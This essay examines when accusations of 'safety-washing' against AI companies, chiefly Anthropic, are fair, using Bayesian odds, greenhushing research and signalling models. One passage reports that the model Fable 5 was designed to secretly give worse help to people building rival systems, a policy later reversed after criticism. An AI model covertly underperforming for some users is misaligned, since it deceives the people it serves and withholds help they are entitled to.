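A commenter on Vaintrob's 2023 post feared that people would misuse the word "safety-washing". The commenter fully expected companies to safety-wash, because advertising a virtue is always easier than having it, but argued that the accusation would be hard to prove. Outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions, but they can hardly ever show objectively that it has chosen the wrong approach to AI safety. Critics would therefore use the word as a "bludgeon" against anyone who disagreed with them.

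Vaintrob didn't want to give people more ways to attack each other, but doubted that AI safety differs so much from other causes, since people aren't sure of the right approach to humane food or climate change either. That seems correct. Environmentalists disagree about nuclear power and carbon offsets, but they can still catch a company that falsely claims to have cut its emissions.

Critics can check many claims about AI too, such as whether a company ran the tests it says it ran, without needing a theory of AI safety. The objection is much stronger when a critic accuses a company of choosing the wrong kind of safety work. The programmer antirez, for example, believes AI may soon be very dangerous but thinks open-weight models are the mildest risk. He expects the first serious accident inside a frontier lab, while it tests a new model. Amodei, in Anthropic's statement, worries that a capable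 open model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defences would take years. If either man called the other's position safety-washing, he would be using the word as the commenter feared.

### What "they profit from it" proves

Accusers usually point out that the company profits from what it says. This is often true, but how strongly it supports the accusation depends on how often sincere companies also profit from what they say.

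Take a critic who thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's safety claim is insincere, meaning that the company doesn't believe it or doesn't care whether it is true. Those are odds of 3 to 7. The critic then learns that the claim makes the company money. By Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (share of insincere claims that are profitable ÷ share of sincere claims that are profitable)

| Insincere claims that are profitable | Sincere claims that are profitable | Odds multiply by | Chance that this claim is insincere |
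|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 3 | 56% |
| 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 34% |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 30% |

AI probably belongs near the bottom of the table, because customers, investors and recruits reward a reputation for safety whether or not the company deserves it. If so, learning that a company profits from its safety claim should raise the critic's suspicion by a few points at most.

An unprofitable claim should be less likely to be insincere. In the middle row, 10% of insincere claims and 25% of sincere ones are unprofitable, so an unprofitable claim has about a 15% chance of being insincere. Some of the companies' warnings may be unprofitable. *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) treats Amodei's constant talk of danger as a marketing problem, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that he talks about danger as marketing.

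Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks. The company warned investors of "political backlash" over its safety stance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*) and said that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But shareholders can sue a company for leaving out serious risks, so an insincere company's lawyers might have written much the same.

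A single safety claim that also helps a company's profits is weak evidence of safety-washing, but a long run of them might be stronger evidence. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, written after the company released its model Fable 5, describes such a run. Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days, even for businesses to which it had promised to keep none. It also limited how much the model would help people build rival models. Anthropic gave safety as a reason for both changes, which also suit its business, and Stratechery calls this "the most beautiful coincidence in the world". If a critic starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that a company is safety-washing, ten independent coincidences that each multiply the odds by 1.2 would raise that to 73%.

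The ten coincidences aren't independent, though, and Stratechery doesn't conclude that Anthropic is insincere. It argues that the company really believes it is the only one taking superintelligence seriously enough, and that this belief happens to fit its talent and business. A sincere company with that belief would produce the same coincidences as a cynical one, so they are good evidence that Anthropic's beliefs suit its interests but almost no evidence that it doesn't hold them. Stratechery finds the sincerity more worrying, because people convinced of their own good intentions can justify a great deal.

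### When every answer counts as guilt

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic said its model Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release publicly, and cynics called this scaremongering as marketing. Two months later, Anthropic released Fable, a version of the model with safeguards. The release also seemed to prove the cynics right, on the reasoning that a company that believed its own warnings would have withheld the model.

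A critic can't reasonably count both releasing a model and withholding it as evidence that a company is safety-washing. Suppose the critic thinks there is a 30% chance that the company is safety-washing, and that it is equally likely to release the model or withhold it. If withholding the model would raise the critic's estimate to 40%, releasing it must lower the estimate to 20%, because the two must average 30%. A critic whose estimate would rise either way should have started with a higher one, and has learned nothing from the company's choice.

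The dispute over the open letter came close to this. Critics accused Anthropic of protecting its business by not signing, and when Amodei explained the decision, Masnick, writing in Techdirt, thought he was "protesting too much". But Masnick's point about distillation doesn't depend on how much Amodei protested. Anthropic could also have signed, which would have been some evidence against the accusation. But OpenAI and Google did sign, after their absence had become a story, and a determined cynic could attribute that to public relations.

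A critic's accusation can still be reasonable if it depends on the details of how the company acts. Releasing a model after calling it too dangerous would be suspicious if the safeguards were weak, but not if they were strong. The critic needs to say which details matter before seeing what the company does.

### What cynicism costs

A company that fears being caught breaking a promise can stop making promises. Researchers who study environmental claims call a related habit, keeping quiet about environmental efforts, "greenhushing". In *Greenhushing* (2017), Xavier Font, Islam Elgammal and Ian Lamond compared audits of 31 small tourism businesses in England's Peak District with the businesses' websites, which mentioned only 30% of their sustainable practices. The owners seem to have worried more about making guests feel guilty than about critics. South Pole, a climate consultancy, reported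 in 2022 that nearly a quarter of surveyed companies that had science-based climate targets planned to publicise them no more than they had to.

Chad Carlos and Ben Lewis studied a case closer to that of AI in *Strategic Silence* (2018). They argue that some companies that had earned a place in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index kept quiet about it to avoid looking like hypocrites.

Someone once suggested a public "wall of shame" for AI companies that backed away from safety promises. A person who was already tracking those promises warned that it would discourage companies from making promises specific enough to break, even though a company that makes real promises and breaks some is usually better than one that makes none. For example, a promise might bring in $3 million of business but carry a one-in-four chance that the company will break it and lose $16 million. The expected loss of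 $4 million exceeds the gain, so the company is better off not making the promise.

Critics can change this by criticising silence too. If saying nothing costs the company $2 million, it should make the promise. The person who had proposed the wall of shame suggested a table that would count silence against companies, with black for those that hadn't promised a given measure, orange for those that had promised it, and green for those that had done it. The tracker's reply called this progress, but argued that nearly all the companies' promises were so vague that critics should concentrate on other things.

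Nobody seems to have shown that an AI company dropped a promise for fear of critics. Anthropic gave other reasons for abandoning its pause commitment. Lawyers may have a stronger effect than critics. In *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, Brinsa (2026) expects the FTC's investigation to turn voluntary safety statements into evidence. Companies also face pressure from politicians. In *Washington's message to AI execs*, Curi (2026) describes politicians in Washington who see AI leaders as a political liability and want them to shut up, sincere or not. In California, at least, large developers can't go completely silent, because state law requires them to publish a safety framework, though they can put very little in it.

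The evidence that accusations drive good staff away is weaker still. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic because he was alarmed by what he had seen in three years there. His complaint was about the company, not its critics. Accusations could also deter people from applying, and outsiders would never hear about those cases. Whether that is a loss depends on whether Bengio is right that safety-minded people should work elsewhere.

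Listeners may also stop telling companies apart. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (2020), Katherine Clayton and colleagues found that a general warning about misleading articles reduced people's belief in true headlines as well as false ones. A general warning that AI companies fake their concern for safety could easily reduce belief in sincere safety claims as well as false ones. Companies do differ, at least on paper, as their scores for the White House commitments showed.

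In the signalling model, a careful supplier is worth 10 to a customer and a careless one 2. Customers who think every safety gesture is fake will pay any supplier the average, 6. A careful supplier then earns 3 if it submits to a three-month outside test, which costs it 3, and 6 if it doesn't. It therefore stops taking the test, which makes the customers' belief true.

Accusations of safety-washing are probably only a small part of why people distrust AI companies. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Amodei says the causes of this distrust go back decades. That explanation is convenient for him, but he also says the most accurate criticism of the companies is that they haven't yet delivered the benefits they promised, and that this is "totally on us".

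### What trust costs

Companies also have no reason to take the outside test if customers believe every safety claim. Suppose customers pay 10 to any company that publishes a page of safety principles, and the page costs 1 to publish. A careful company then earns 9 from the page but only 7 from the test, and a careless company also earns 9 from the page. The test is worth taking only if customers trust its result and doubt the page.

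People who worried about AI may have been too trusting in the past. One commenter under Vaintrob's post thought that safety teams at the big companies had "far too placated" those who feared extinction. Another, who had studied the Fair Trade movement, reported that standards seemed to drop and weak certificates seemed to become more common once major companies joined. This commenter considered this only weak evidence about AI, and still thought the companies had to take part in decisions about safety.

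Suspicion of a company's safety claims sometimes leads it to change its policy. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it disclosed that the model would secretly give worse help to people building rival systems. Stratechery describes this as the most controversial part of the launch. Anthropic then changed the policy, so that Fable passes such requests to an older model and tells the user. If customers had accepted the safety explanation without complaint, some might still be getting worse answers without knowing it.

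### What a fair accusation contains

A vague accusation is about as cheap as a page of principles. An honest critic and a scheming rival can both call a company's safety work "theatre", and nobody can prove either of them wrong. A specific accusation is riskier to make, so it deserves more attention. It should contain four things, shown here for the company that called its agent "our safest yet":

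1. **The claim.** "On 3 March the company said that its new agent does less serious damage than the old one."
2. **The contrary evidence.** "We gave both agents the same 500 long jobs. The new one wrongly deleted 30 files and the old one 12."
3. **The alleged state of mind.** "We don't know whether the company knew this. We think it was careless, because the test took us two days."
4. **What would change the accuser's view.** "If the company publishes a fair test on long jobs in which the new agent does better, we will withdraw this."

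The accuser should also disclose any stake in the matter, as in "We sell a competing agent." A critic can leave open what the accused knew or intended, as long as the critic says so and avoids words like "lying" that imply an intent to deceive.

Masnick's article does well by this standard until the end. It quotes Amodei, argues against him and concedes points in his favour. But it says only that Anthropic's warnings are "awfully convenient", which could mean anything from luck to fraud, and it doesn't say what Anthropic could do, short of dropping the policy, to change Masnick's mind.

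When Amodei called for outside evaluators to get "employee-like access" to AI companies, Legum thought it unclear what that would mean in practice. A month later Anthropic announced that it had given staff from METR, the independent evaluator, company hardware, office space and internal tools. Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, explains that METR will publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto them, though it can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. This should make Legum less suspicious about access, but it doesn't address the other half of the complaint, that Anthropic isn't slowing down.

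Sharka could use the same arrangement to make his charge testable. The companies say their fears come from tests he hasn't seen, and METR's staff can now see some of Anthropic's. He could say in advance which findings would persuade him that Anthropic means what it says. If no findings would, his accusation doesn't depend on anything Anthropic does.
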